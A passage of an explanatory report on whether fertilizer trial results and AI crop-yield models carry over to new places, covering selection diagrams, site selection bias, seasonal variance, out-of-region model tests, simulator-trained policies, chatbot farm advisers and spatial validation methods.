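If c is 0, the average is 0.65 t/ha and the fertilizer loses money, but if c is 2.5, the average is 1.4 t/ha and the fertilizer is profitable. Reweighting the results from A and B cannot determine which value of c is correct. An analyst who drops soil C and rescales the other two shares gets 0.93 t/ha, but this assumes that soil C responds like the average of the other fields.

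Overlap can also be too thin to give a precise estimate. Suppose that responses on the same soil have a standard deviation of 1 t/ha. For the district with 80% soil B, the reweighted average has a standard error of about 0.15 t/ha if 30 of the 100 trials were on soil B. If only 5 were, the standard error is about 0.36 t/ha, because those five trials get 80% of the weight.

### Selection diagrams

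Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams to show which differences between two places matter. Arrows run from causes to effects, so the fertilizer example starts as

fertilizer → yield ← soil

The analyst then adds a node S with an arrow to every variable whose causes may differ between the places. Omitting an arrow means claiming that the variable is determined in the same way in each place.

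| What differs between the places | Arrow | Consequence for the inference |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of soils | S → soil | Reweight by soil |
| How much fertilizer farmers usually apply | S → fertilizer | Ignore it, because the trials set the rate at random |
| How farmers rate their soil | S → rating | Don't reweight by the rating |
| Something unrecorded that affects yield directly | S → yield | The trials can't provide the effect |

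The arrow into yield means that the measured effect can't be assumed to hold in the new place, because the same fertilizer on the same recorded soil may produce a different yield there. This is the response shift described in the first section. The effect must then be estimated from data collected in the new place. Ordinary farm records are enough if the farmers who use more fertilizer don't differ in other ways that affect yield. Usually they do differ, and then only a local trial can measure the effect.

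Reweighting by farmers' soil ratings can give the wrong answer. Farmers' opinions of their soil don't affect the crop, but they correlate with the response because they reflect the real soil. Suppose that 90% of the fields that farmers in the trial district call good have soil A, and the average response on these fields is 1.85 t/ha. In the new district, where soil A is rare, farmers also call the better B fields good, so only 40% of the "good" fields have soil A. The average response on "good" fields there is 1.1 t/ha, but an analyst who reweights by rating would use 1.85. If nobody recorded the soil itself, the analyst can't detect the mistake from the data. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same records can fit two diagrams that require different formulas, so the analyst has to choose between them using knowledge of how the places differ.

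*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether transport is possible in diagrams with many variables. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), the underlying criterion is both necessary and sufficient, so where it fails, no other method can succeed on the same assumptions. Transport may still be possible under stronger assumptions. For example, a researcher who assumes that the response rises linearly with soil pH can calculate a value for soil C, but that value is only as reliable as the assumption.

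### Trial sites are rarely a random sample

The statistician R. A. Fisher justified applying trial results to other farms by treating the trial farms as a random sample of a larger population, as Piepho (2026) recounts in *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments in agronomy*. The spread of results between the trial farms then shows how much results are likely to vary on other farms in that population, even if the causes are unknown. Plant breeders now call such a population a target population of environments. This approach estimates the average effect in the population and the spread around it, but it doesn't predict the effect in a particular district.

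It also fails if the sites aren't a random sample. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions*, reviewed recent farm trials and found that most used selected farmers or plots, which may differ a lot from most smallholders and their plots.

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) measured how much site selection can matter in a U.S. energy-saving program. The company Opower mailed households reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbors'. It ran 111 randomized trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used household data from the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the other 101, adjusting for differences such as house size and type of heating.

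| | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| Average at the first 10 sites | 1.7% |
| Prediction for the next 101 sites, by reweighting | 1.67% |
| Prediction for the next 101 sites, by a linear model | 1.92% |
| Actual average at the next 101 sites | 1.26% |

Adjusting for household characteristics hardly helped, and in the linear model made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating had responded more strongly at the first ten sites and were more common at the later ones, so the model predicted a larger effect at the later sites, where the actual effect was smaller. Predictions for individual sites did not correlate with the results.

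The early sites differed in ways that the household data didn't capture. Utilities in environmentalist areas joined sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also started with the households that used the most electricity and expanded to others later. Both choices were defensible, and the developers of site-specific nutrient management also started on favorable land.

Characteristics of the place may matter more than those of individuals when predicting an effect at a new site. In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii repeated one study of family size and parents' work more than 100 times with census data from around the world. Accounting for differences between places reduced prediction errors more than accounting for differences between individuals. This study and Allcott's both concern people's behavior, and crops may depend more on the individual field.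 But a farm tool that records only soil properties could miss differences between districts in seed supply or in how well advisers support farmers.

Allcott's results also offer some support for transporting effects between sites. Predictions from randomized trials at other sites had smaller errors than estimates from a site's own records without a randomized comparison. The same could be true of farm records in which farmers chose their own fertilizer rates.

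### From a managed trial to an ordinary farm

Trials on research stations often lack overlap with farm conditions by design. *Incorporating male sterility increases hybrid maize yield* describes trials in Kenya, South Africa and Zimbabwe from 2017 to 2019. On the plots with optimal conditions, researchers applied the recommended fertilizer, controlled weeds and insects, and irrigated whenever drought threatened. Those plots provide no information about yields in a weedy field in a dry year. Stations can create some of the missing conditions. For their low-nitrogen trials, the researchers used fields that had received no nitrogen for at least four seasons and removed the stalks after each harvest. This provides overlap in soil nitrogen, but not necessarily in weeds, planting dates or other conditions that differ on poor farms.

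Trials on farms still differ from ordinary farming in some ways. Laajaj and colleagues studied 336 farmers in 48 villages in western Kenya who tested packages of inputs for maize or soybean. Villagers had nominated about half of them as good farmers, and the researchers picked the others at random. The farmers weeded the trial plots, but an agronomist led the planting, fertilizing and harvesting. The team used regression to estimate how the extra yield varied with management, soil and the farmer's characteristics. They then used these estimates, rather than soil classes, to calculate the extra yield under the conditions on representative farmers' ordinary plots.

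The table shows the value of the extra grain for each dollar spent on the package.

| | Maize | Soybean |
|---|---|---|
| Trial conditions, corrected for missing plants and failed plots | $3.90 | $12.50 |
| Trial conditions, without those corrections | $4.00 | $6.30 |
| Ordinary conditions on representative farms | $4.20 | $0.60 |

Soybean looked three times as good as maize in the trials, but on ordinary farms it would lose money. Weeding and general care were better on the trial plots than on the same farmers' other plots, and adjusting for this lowered the estimate for both crops. Adjusting for soil raised it for maize and lowered it for soybean. No single percentage discount would have been right for both crops, though agronomists sometimes apply one to trial yields. The adjusted figures leave out the cost of labor, and they are uncertain because the regressions explained only 19% to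 26% of the variation in extra yield.

The correction for missing plants also shows why the transport formula should use conditions that the treatment doesn't change. About 91% of the maize plants survived on plots with the full package, compared with 79% on the control plots, possibly because fertilizer suppressed a parasitic weed. Comparing the plots as if they had equal numbers of plants therefore removes part of the benefit. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss the same problem in medicine, where a drug changes patients' cholesterol levels. The analyst then has to weight by the levels patients would have under treatment instead of the levels in the untreated population.

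Farmers who leave a trial can also distort its results. Two-thirds of the maize farmers and 59% of the soybean farmers missed at least one of the three seasons. Those who completed all three had larger gains, so counting only them would have overstated the average gain by 28% for maize and 64% for soybean.

### One season is a sample of one

Fisher regarded seasons as a random sample too, which means that a trial from a single year has a sample size of one however many farms took part. In a simplified version of the formula that Piepho gives, the variance of the average response is

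F/m + S/n + E/(m × n)

where m is the number of farms and n the number of seasons. F is the variance of the response between farms, S is the variance between seasons, and E is all the remaining variance, including plot noise. Adding farms reduces the first and last terms but not S/n. For an illustration, take standard deviations of 0.6 t/ha between farms, 0.4 between seasons and 0.8 for the rest.

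| Design | Standard error of the average response (t/ha) |
|---|---|
| 100 farms, one season | 0.41 |
| 400 farms, one season | 0.40 |
| 20 farms, five seasons | 0.24 |

Researchers with data from one season can't estimate S, so they would normally leave it out. With 100 farms, they would report a standard error of 0.10 t/ha, a quarter of the true value.

Rosenzweig and Udry (2020), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, examined how misleading results from a single year can be. They measured the return on money farmers spend around planting, such as on land preparation and fertilizer. Their data from northern Ghana covered 1,352 households over three years. Some households had received cash grants or rainfall insurance at random, which let the researchers separate the effect of spending more from other differences between farmers who spend more and those who spend less.

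In one group of neighboring Ghanaian communities, the estimated returns in the three years were 54%, −192% and 248%. A researcher who visited only in the second year would have concluded that farmers lost almost two dollars on each extra dollar they spent. Estimation error inflates these swings. Rosenzweig and Udry calculate that it accounts for about half the variance between all the estimates from the region. Even after they used the more cautious of two methods to pull the estimates toward the overall average, the three returns were still 32%, −112% and 146%.

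They then combined the estimated effect of rain on returns with long rainfall records, 65 years for northern Ghana and 26 for a village in India. Even a study that measured the return perfectly in one random year would have only a 1% to 2% chance of coming within 10 percentage points of the long-run average, and about a 6% chance of coming within 50 points. Yearly changes in other factors, such as crop prices, would reduce these chances further. But the estimates of how strongly returns depend on rain are imprecise, and the chances are better if the true dependence is weaker.

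This calculation is the transport formula with rainfall as the site condition. The researchers estimate the return at each level of rain, then weight it by how often that level occurs. The result is the average return over many years, but a farmer can't use it to predict next season's return.

Comparing wet villages with dry ones in a single year can be a poor guide to the effect of rain. Rosenzweig and Udry made this comparison in Ghana and used the results to predict returns in later years from the rain that actually fell. The correlations between predicted and actual returns were −0.20, 0.38 and 0.44, none of them distinguishable from zero with only 11 groups of communities. This is probably because wetter areas are also wealthier, so the comparison mixes the effect of rain with that of wealth. Following the same farmers for two years gave reasonably close predictions for the third. A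 tool trained on data from hundreds of sites in one season may therefore predict poorly how the response changes with the weather.

### Can mechanistic crop models go further?

Reweighting can only average responses that someone has measured. A mechanistic crop model simulates growth from equations for processes such as photosynthesis and water use, so it can calculate a response for soil C from that soil's properties. Its supporters argue that the laws governing plant growth are the same everywhere and only the inputs change. In a selection diagram, their claim is that no arrow runs from S to yield once the model includes all the relevant inputs.

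*AgriPINN* (2026) formalizes the argument for a neural network whose training penalizes it for violating an equation of plant growth. If the equation still holds in the new conditions, the network's error there has an upper limit that depends on its error in the training conditions and on how far it violates the equation. Meeting that condition is the difficult part, because the equation doesn't hold if it leaves out whatever limits the crop in the new place.

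*CERES–Maize Model for Determining the Optimum Planting Dates* cites a test in Nigeria of CERES-Maize, a widely used maize model. The model predicted the timing of crop development reliably only where nitrogen was plentiful, and the testers concluded that it needed an additional factor for nitrogen stress. Many farmers who want fertilizer advice have fields that are short of nitrogen.

*Using CERES-Maize and ENSO as Decision Support Tools* describes how researchers in Ghana set the CERES-Maize model's parameters for a maize variety using experiments on irrigated, nutrient-rich plots in the south. They considered the results valid for the north. This is reasonable for traits of the variety, which don't change with location. But predictions for a dry or nutrient-poor field in the north depend on the model's equations for water and nutrient stress, which those experiments did not test.

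Mechanistic models also need local data. *Can Crop Models Identify Critical Gaps in Genetics, Environment, and Management Interactions?* summarizes a comparison of 23 maize models at sites in France, the United States, Brazil and Tanzania. The middle half of the predicted yields spanned 2 to 4 t/ha when the modelers had little information about a site, and about 1 t/ha when they had detailed information. *Options for calibrating CERES-maize genotype specific parameters under data-scarce environments* reports that CERES-Maize became less accurate with each reduction in the number of station experiments used for calibration, from eight down to two.

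According to *Integrating Plant Science and Crop Modeling*, the comparison of 23 models found that averaging at least eight to ten of them could give accurate yield estimates. However, the models' estimates of how much yield would change with more carbon dioxide in the air differed widely. As with the learned models in the second section, models that estimate yield accurately may still be wrong about how it responds to a change.

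A recent comparison with learned models gives mechanistic models some support. Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting*, tested both kinds on regional yields of maize in 36 countries and wheat in 27. The mechanistic model, LPJmL, had a typical error of 34% of the average yield for maize and 24% for wheat, compared with 23% and 16% for the best learned models. But it was slightly better than the best learned model at predicting the yearly ups and downs in a region's wheat yields, with a median correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.27. For maize, its correlation was lower, at 0.22 compared with 0.33.

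LPJmL ran with the same default settings worldwide, so a locally calibrated model might do better. The learned models had trained on earlier years from the same countries, so the comparison tests how well the models carry over to new seasons, not to new places. It also concerns yields rather than responses to fertilizer.

The Corn Belt trials tested fertilizer advice from a mechanistic model, Maize-N, and it lost farmers more money than advice from any other tool. So although a crop model can estimate a value for soil C where reweighting can't, someone still has to check that estimate with trials on soil C.

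## How well do current AI models carry over to new places?

A model's out-of-site error, meaning its error in places left entirely out of the training data, directly measures how well it carries over to new places. Most published scores instead come from random cross-validation, in which the test fields usually have neighbors in the training data. Tests from 2025 and 2026 that held out whole places found losses ranging from a few percentage points of accuracy to all of a model's apparent skill.

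### Maize yields in a country left out of training

Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, used satellite images to predict 6,404 maize yields from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania between 2017 and 2022. The study compared nine models, with three algorithms for each of three kinds of input. The first input was rainfall and standard measures such as the greenness of the vegetation. The second was the output of Prithvi, a large neural network that IBM and NASA trained on satellite images, and the third was the output of ViT-Base, a large neural network trained on ordinary photographs.

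Adjei tested each model in two ways. The first, random cross-validation, split the pooled observations into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. The second, harder test left out one country at a time and predicted its yields using data from the other four.

| | Random cross-validation | Country left out |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.17 to 0.30 | −0.09 to −0.03 |
| Typical error (kg/ha) | 1,527 to 1,664 | 1,850 to 1,908 |

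A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than using the test data's own average. That is a demanding standard, because someone arriving in a new country doesn't know its average yield. A baseline they could use is the average of the training countries, and predicting that for every field gives a typical error of about 1,946 kg/ha. The models beat this baseline by 2% to 5%, so a little of what they learned applied in new countries.

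The drop in R² between the two tests was 0.205 to 0.362, depending on the model. (The paper's text gives 0.216 to 0.384, which doesn't match its own tables.)

Even the scores from random cross-validation may largely reflect differences between countries. Average yields ranged from 1,256 kg/ha in Nigeria to 3,993 kg/ha in Rwanda, and the figures for each country imply that differences between national averages make up 27% of the total variation in yield. Predicting each field's yield from its country's average alone would therefore give an R² of about 0.27, higher than five of the nine models achieved. However, Adjei trained the models on the logarithm of yield, which tends to make predictions too low once they are converted back, so the models may have learned somewhat more than their scores suggest.

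Adjei had hardly any measured fields in Nigeria and used official statistics for whole administrative areas as proxies. Each statistic was placed at the center of its area, where the satellite image may show no maize. Bad Nigerian data don't explain the failure, because the models with standard measures still had an R² between −0.14 and −0.28 in the held-out countries when Nigeria was excluded.

Prithvi might also do better than it did here. It is designed to take a series of images, but Adjei gave it one composite image per season and didn't train it further on African data.

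Adjei attributes the prediction errors to differences in yield between countries, since Rwanda and Nigeria were the hardest to predict. But different average yields don't necessarily prevent a model from working in a new country. Kenya and Tanzania have fields that yield more than 8,000 kg/ha, so a model could learn to recognize high yields from them if its inputs contain the relevant information. The more basic problem is probably that images and rainfall data leave out seed, fertilizer and soil fertility, so fields with similar data have different yields in different countries.

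All these models predict the level of yield, not how yield responds to an input. A model can get the fertilizer rate right even when it gets the yield level wrong, as Model 1 did earlier. The study gives reason for caution about scores from random cross-validation, but it does not test fertilizer advice.

### AlphaEarth in the Corn Belt and Argentina

Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations model condenses a year of satellite, climate and terrain data into 64 numbers for each 10-meter square of land. It learned from some three billion images worldwide, which gives some reason to hope that these numbers mean the same thing everywhere. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by splitting the US Corn Belt into a humid eastern part and a western part with hotter summers and harsher winters, then training random forests in one part and testing them in the other. Some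 of the random forests used the AlphaEarth numbers, and others used features that the researchers had built from Landsat images, temperature and rainfall.

| County yields | R² with AlphaEarth | R² with hand-built features |
|---|---|---|
| Maize, same states in other years included in training | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Maize, east to west | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Maize, west to east | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Soybean, same states in other years included in training | 0.75 | 0.78 |
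| Soybean, east to west | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Soybean, west to east | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Soybean, United States to Argentina | −2.13 | 0.27 |

The models' scores in their home region did not indicate which features would work elsewhere. In Argentina, the squared error with AlphaEarth was about three times the variance of the yields. The hand-built features did far better, with an R² of 0.27, but that figure pools six years. In single years, their R² ranged from −0.29 to 0.30 and was mostly close to zero, so they were of little use for telling high-yield counties from low-yield ones in the same season.

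When Ma and colleagues plotted the AlphaEarth numbers, eastern and western counties formed separate groups that met only along the boundary. Such plots can exaggerate separation, but the test scores are consistent with it. AlphaEarth seems to have removed much of the overlap between two regions with fairly similar weather and vegetation. The researchers suspect the cause is its training data, which included elevation, gravity measurements and Wikipedia articles about places. All of these help identify a location, which is useful in the region where a model is trained but misleading in other regions.

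The contrast was smaller for individual fields. With AlphaEarth, the R² for maize fell from 0.43 in the training region to 0.25 when the model was transferred west and 0.33 when it was transferred east. With the hand-built features, it fell from 0.45 to 0.38 in the west and 0.34 in the east.

Some models transferred well when the task was to recognize what farmers had done. AlphaEarth models trained in the west explained 43% of the variation in tillage between eastern counties, close to the 47% they explained in the west and twice as much as models using hand-built features. Models trained in the east correctly classified 88% of western fields as planted with cover crops or not when they used AlphaEarth, and 84% when they used the hand-built features. Ma and colleagues suggest that such practices depend less on the region than yields do.

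Both results were much worse in the opposite direction. Eastern AlphaEarth models had an R² of −0.35 for tillage in western counties, and western models were right about cover crops on only about half the eastern fields, no better than chance. A successful transfer from one region to another is therefore weak evidence that the reverse would work.

### Local labels, fine-tuning and domain adaptation

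*From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to adapt a crop-mapping model, which labels each 30-meter satellite pixel as maize, soybean or something else, to a new place. The team trained models on 400,000 labeled pixels from one part of the Corn Belt and moved them to a similar area nearby, to an area on the edge of the belt and to Vojvodina in Serbia, where the average farm has 3.6 hectares.

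At the nearby site, the best unchanged model labeled 92.1% of the test pixels correctly, compared with 95.2% for a new model trained on 9,000 local labels. Both figures probably overstate accuracy, because the researchers kept only maize and soybean pixels with a regular eight-year cropping pattern, but the transfer clearly worked. In Serbia, the best unchanged model reached 74.8% and a new local model 85.5%.

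Domain adaptation needs images from the new site but no labels. Long and colleagues trained the model to produce similar internal features at both sites while learning the crop labels from the old site. On the edge of the Corn Belt, where unchanged models often found less than half the maize, this greatly improved results for both crops but caused more errors on other land. At the nearby site, it raised one model from 84.9% to 91.2%, still slightly below the best unchanged model. In Serbia, it reduced overall accuracy.

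Aligning the features of two places causes errors when the places really differ. Long and colleagues found many errors around the city of Omaha because the training site was mostly maize and soybean. The problem is worse for fertilizer advice. Maize looks much the same in most places, so crop maps fail mainly because the images change. But Fields A and B already look alike in the data, so aligning their features can't reveal that they need different fertilizer rates.

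Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on labeled data from the new place. In Serbia, fine-tuning with 4,000 labels raised accuracy only from 74.8% to 76.1%, after the researchers had balanced the three classes. A local model trained on more than twice as many labels reached 85.5%, but its map missed much of the cropland and broke fields into fragments.

Long and colleagues recommend training a local model once there are roughly 3,000 labels per class for an area of 185 by 170 km in the Corn Belt, and transferring an existing model when there are too few. Someone can label a crop by looking at the field, but measuring a response to fertilizer takes at least two plots and a whole season. The trials that Nziguheba and colleagues analyzed covered only 4,445 fields in total across 11 African countries. Most districts could not collect thousands of such measurements to train their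 own model of fertilizer response.

A few local measurements can still correct the overall level of a model's predictions. In the African maize data, the spread of yields within countries implies that measuring four randomly chosen fields in each country and using their average to predict the rest would give a typical error of about 1,750 kg/ha. That is lower than the error of any of Adjei's nine models in a new country. The average doesn't show which farms yield more than others, but an adviser could combine it with the differences that a model predicts.

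The evidence for simpler models is mixed. In Adjei's study, the R² of ridge regression, a linear method, fell by 0.205 to 0.284 in a new country, compared with 0.253 to 0.362 for the two methods based on decision trees, partly because its R² was lower to begin with. In new countries, ridge regression was the best algorithm with the neural-network inputs and the worst with the standard measures, but results varied too much between countries for any of these rankings to be reliable. In crop mapping, random forests transferred well to the nearby site but deteriorated more than neural networks when the sites differed more. Simpler inputs have done better. Ma and colleagues used the same algorithm throughout, and features with a physical meaning beat AlphaEarth in every yield transfer.

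### Policies that learn in crop simulators

Someone using a yield model still has to work out what to do. Reinforcement learning directly trains a policy for choosing actions. The program tries actions such as applying nitrogen this week, receives a reward such as the season's profit, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. This takes thousands of seasons, so researchers use crop simulators instead of fields.

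Early work concentrated on nitrogen. CropGym (2021) let programs learn when to fertilize a simulated crop. In 2022, gym-DSSAT did the same for nitrogen and irrigation on maize, and CyclesGym added decisions that span several years. Each program worked with a fixed list of measurements, a fixed set of actions and one way of calculating the reward. According to *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), nobody had systematically tested how well the learned policies work when farms differ.

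Their own test uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement learning in three simulators, DSSAT, WOFOST and Cycles. The prompt lists the available measurements, the permitted actions and the goal, so the same model can run on farms with different equipment. A score of 0 means the model did as well as doing nothing, and a score of 1 means it did as well as a simple set of rules taken from agronomic guidance. Those rules are not the best possible, so scores can go well above 1. The results below are for models that reason in writing before they act. Without that step, training often produced a model that did almost nothing.

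**Tier 1** changes the weather, the crop or the prices. After training in normal weather, the language model managed simulated chickpea and potato in drought, wet, hot and cold seasons. In every kind of weather, it earned the equivalent of 1.2 to 3.5 tonnes of crop per hectare more than a conventional neural network with the same amount of practice. It also did better than the conventional network on crops absent from training, though the gains were uneven. On those crops, the conventional network did worse on average than doing nothing. When prices changed in a 19-year rotation of maize and soybean, the language model scored 1.07 and the conventional network 0.99.

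**Tier 2** changes the measurements, the actions or the goal. Renaming measurements, adding new ones, or removing those on weather or past management did little harm, and the model scored between 4.4 and 5.4 in all these cases. But when the researchers removed four measurements that show whether the crop needs an input, the score fell to 0.94, below the same model's score before training. This resembles a real tool that lacks data on soil acidity.

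New combinations of actions were harder. Training on nitrogen and water together raised the model's score on a new menu of actions by 0.29, but training on them only in separate menus lowered it by 0.44. Other software differences between the menus may have contributed. Changing the goal caused less trouble. A model trained only for high yield still beat the untrained model when prompted to aim for profit or for careful use of water or nutrients.

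**Tier 3** moves the model to another simulator or to a new combination of simulator, actions and goal. The table gives the scores for profit.

| Training | DSSAT | WOFOST | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 2.33–2.35 | 0.98 |
| One other simulator | 0.31–0.45 | 1.94–2.13 | 0.85–0.89 |
| A mixture without the tested combination | 0.81 | 2.10 | 0.96 |
| The tested combination itself | 0.94 | 2.99 | 1.08 |

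In WOFOST and Cycles, models trained in another simulator did worse than the untrained model. DSSAT appears to be an exception only because the untrained model's answers there were never in the required format, so they were counted as doing nothing. The model trained on the mixture achieved 86% of the possible gain in DSSAT but did slightly worse than the untrained model in WOFOST and Cycles.

A new simulator changes the measurements, actions and locations as well as the crop's response, so these results can't identify which change caused the loss of skill. Gui and colleagues consider the crop's response a likely candidate because the prompt never describes it. If they are right, the model kept its skill while the equations for the simulated crop stayed the same and lost it when those equations changed, as would happen under response shift.

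### The gap between simulator and field

Moving from a simulator to a real field changes the crop's response again, because crop models can leave out something that limits the real crop. A policy then earns rewards for the wrong actions during training, and a test in the same simulator will not reveal the mistake. For example, a simulator that ignores aluminum toxicity could reward heavy fertilizer use on acid soil. Gui and colleagues tested their policies only in simulators, and they advise against using them to schedule planting or inputs without local agronomic review and field trials.

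*Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026), which tests a system of language models that advises on maize during the season, has the same limitation. It compares the system's advice with the standard regional package of practices at one irrigated and one rainfed site in South Asia. The weather data for the 11 seasons are historical and the soil profiles come from local experts, but the harvests are simulated.

### Language-model advisers on real farms

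At least one team has tested an AI model's farm advice by measuring a harvest. In 2024, researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln entered ChatGPT-4o in a farm management contest in which experienced farmers managed similar maize plots. They gave it data on soil, weather and past performance and asked it for decisions throughout the season. The university's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o's plot ranked in the top third for yield and significantly outyielded the average farmer's plot. The model used irrigation water less efficiently than average, and its profit was less impressive, partly because of grain sales that it did not decide.

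This result is encouraging for a model that newer ones have since overtaken, but it comes from one contest at one place. The researchers sometimes changed the advice, so the result reflects their decisions as well as the model's advice. ChatGPT also did worse when it lacked current forecasts, irrigation costs or data on differences within the field, and many farms lack this information. One of the researchers won a category of the 2025 contest with the help of AI, according to the trade press article *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026).

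*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) split chatbot answers to questions from Bihar, India, into single facts and compared these with facts that experts had approved. Fine-tuning on selected agricultural data made the answers more complete, and a small fine-tuned model matched or beat much more expensive ones. This kind of test catches false statements but can't show whether correct general advice suits a particular field.

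Expert ratings have a similar limit. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, had a language model write advice for rice growers from data on 28 fields of one Japanese farm, then revise it ten times. Twelve crop scientists scored every version. Their scores rose by about a third over the first three revisions and later fell below the starting point. The later versions scored higher on how they treated costs, although the model had no cost data. Language models scored the same advice 1.4 to 2.3 points too high on every criterion.

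Several projects measured whether farmers use the advice. At two sites in *Kissan-Dost* (2026), farmers largely abandoned a dashboard of sensor data, then used a chatbot connected to soil sensors almost daily. The nonprofit PxD randomly assigned coffee farmers to advice written by people or by AI and found that they listened to slightly more of the AI-written calls. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) cites a survey in which 70% of farmers said they had applied advice from its chatbot, FarmerChat, within 30 days. *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, by the survey firm 60 Decibels, describes interviews with 450 users in Kenya. Farmers can follow wrong advice as readily as right advice, so none of these figures shows that crops benefited. Writing for CGIAR in *Beyond the model*, Kpodo (2026) similarly argues that usefulness in practice matters as much as technical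 scores.

Two larger trials of the FarmerChat chatbot are under way and will measure farm outcomes. One is a randomized trial in Nakuru County, Kenya, that compares villages with and without the chatbot. It covers 600 villages and runs until March 2027. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) lists the trial's secondary outcomes as productivity and income, after knowledge and adoption of good practices. The other trial, registered as *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages and runs until December 2027. It includes productivity among its main outcomes. Together, the trials could show whether the chatbot's effect differs between the two countries.

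A third trial, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, will measure fertilizer use, yield and profit margins in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. Every farmer in the trial has access to the AI adviser, so the trial can compare ways of presenting the advice but can't show whether farmers do better with the adviser than without it.

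## How can a tool be tested locally before people rely on it?

Local validation means testing a tool against measured outcomes at the place where people will use it. Developers usually start with data they already have, which is cheap, but as the previous section showed, the score depends heavily on which data they leave out of training. To find out whether the advice beats what farmers already do, someone has to grow some crops with the advice and others with the farmers' usual methods. Yields on ordinary plots vary so much that a convincing comparison needs more fields than one village can usually supply.

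### Which data to leave out

Suppose a developer has results from 200 fertilizer trials, spread evenly over ten districts and five years. The table shows four ways to use these results to test a model.

| Method | Trials left out of training in each round | Use of the tool that this resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random tenth | Other fields scattered among the trial fields, in the same years |
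| Spatial block | All trials in one block of the map | Fields some distance from any trial |
| Leave one site out | All trials in one district | A district where nobody has run a trial |
| Leave one year out | All trials from one year | Another season in the same districts |

None of these matches a tool's first season in a new district, when both the place and the weather are new. To test for that, the developer has to predict each district's trials in each year from the other nine districts in the other four years. Each round uses 144 trials for training and only 4 for testing, but the developer still predicts every trial once over the 50 rounds.

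Testing a model on a year left out of its training data is informative only if the data include enough different years. On seven rain-fed wheat fields in Montana, researchers trained models on two harvests and predicted the third. The yield predictions were least accurate when both training years were dry and the test year was wet. The fields lie fallow every second year, so it took five years to collect three harvests. Three harvests cover only a small part of the weather a farmer will face.

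### The dispute over spatial validation

Ecologists and statisticians disagree about when to test a model on whole blocks of the map that were left out of its training. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, tested a random forest that predicted forest biomass, the weight of the trees per hectare, from satellite, climate and terrain data. They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 one-kilometer squares.

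| Test | R² | Typical error (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths left out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Whole clusters of squares left out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

They then predicted 1,000 squares one at a time, each time removing all training data within a set distance of the square. With nothing removed, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to almost zero beyond 100 km. A model that used only map coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance, so the full model had apparently learned where forest biomass was high but little about why. Random validation did not reveal this because biomass is similar in places up to about 120 km apart, so nearly every test square had training squares nearby with similar values.

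Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. Users of a map want to know its average error over the whole area. If much of that area is close to training data, a test that uses only distant points makes the map look worse than it is.

Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error. They trained random forests on samples of 500 squares and estimated the error by several validation methods, repeating this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. When the training squares covered the area evenly or at random, random validation was nearly unbiased. When the squares were clustered, it underestimated the error. The spatial methods overestimated the error in all three patterns.

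They recommend testing on a probability sample of the target area. Researchers pick new test locations at random, giving every location in the area a known chance above zero of being chosen. The average squared error at those locations is then an unbiased estimate of the average across the whole area, even if some of them are next to training data.

The two results are compatible because Ploton and colleagues had dense clusters of data with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues agree that random validation is too optimistic for clustered data. In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) propose choosing the validation method according to where people will use the predictions. If the places on the map are typically 60 km from the nearest training point, the test points should also be about 60 km from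 their nearest training points.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with this method and added a case where the model moves to a region with no training data. Their method gave reliable estimates in every case except the new region, where both it and the spatial method gave estimates that were too optimistic. This happened because no part of the old region differed from the rest as much as the new region did. The poor scores in the previous section for countries left out of training could therefore still be too good for a country that differs more from the others. Only measurements from a new region can establish how well a tool works there.

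### Growing the advised rate beside local practice

A probability sample is harder to use for fertilizer advice than for forests because it requires running a trial at each chosen location rather than measuring the trees there.

In the simplest local trial, each farmer grows one plot at the tool's rate and another at the usual local rate, with the same seed, planting date and weeding. A coin toss decides which plot gets which rate, because otherwise the tool's rate might tend to get the better land. Somebody then weighs both harvests and subtracts the cost of the fertilizer from the value of each. A third plot at the tool's average rate, which the Ethiopian trial lacked, would show how much of the gain comes from tailoring the rate and how much from using more fertilizer.

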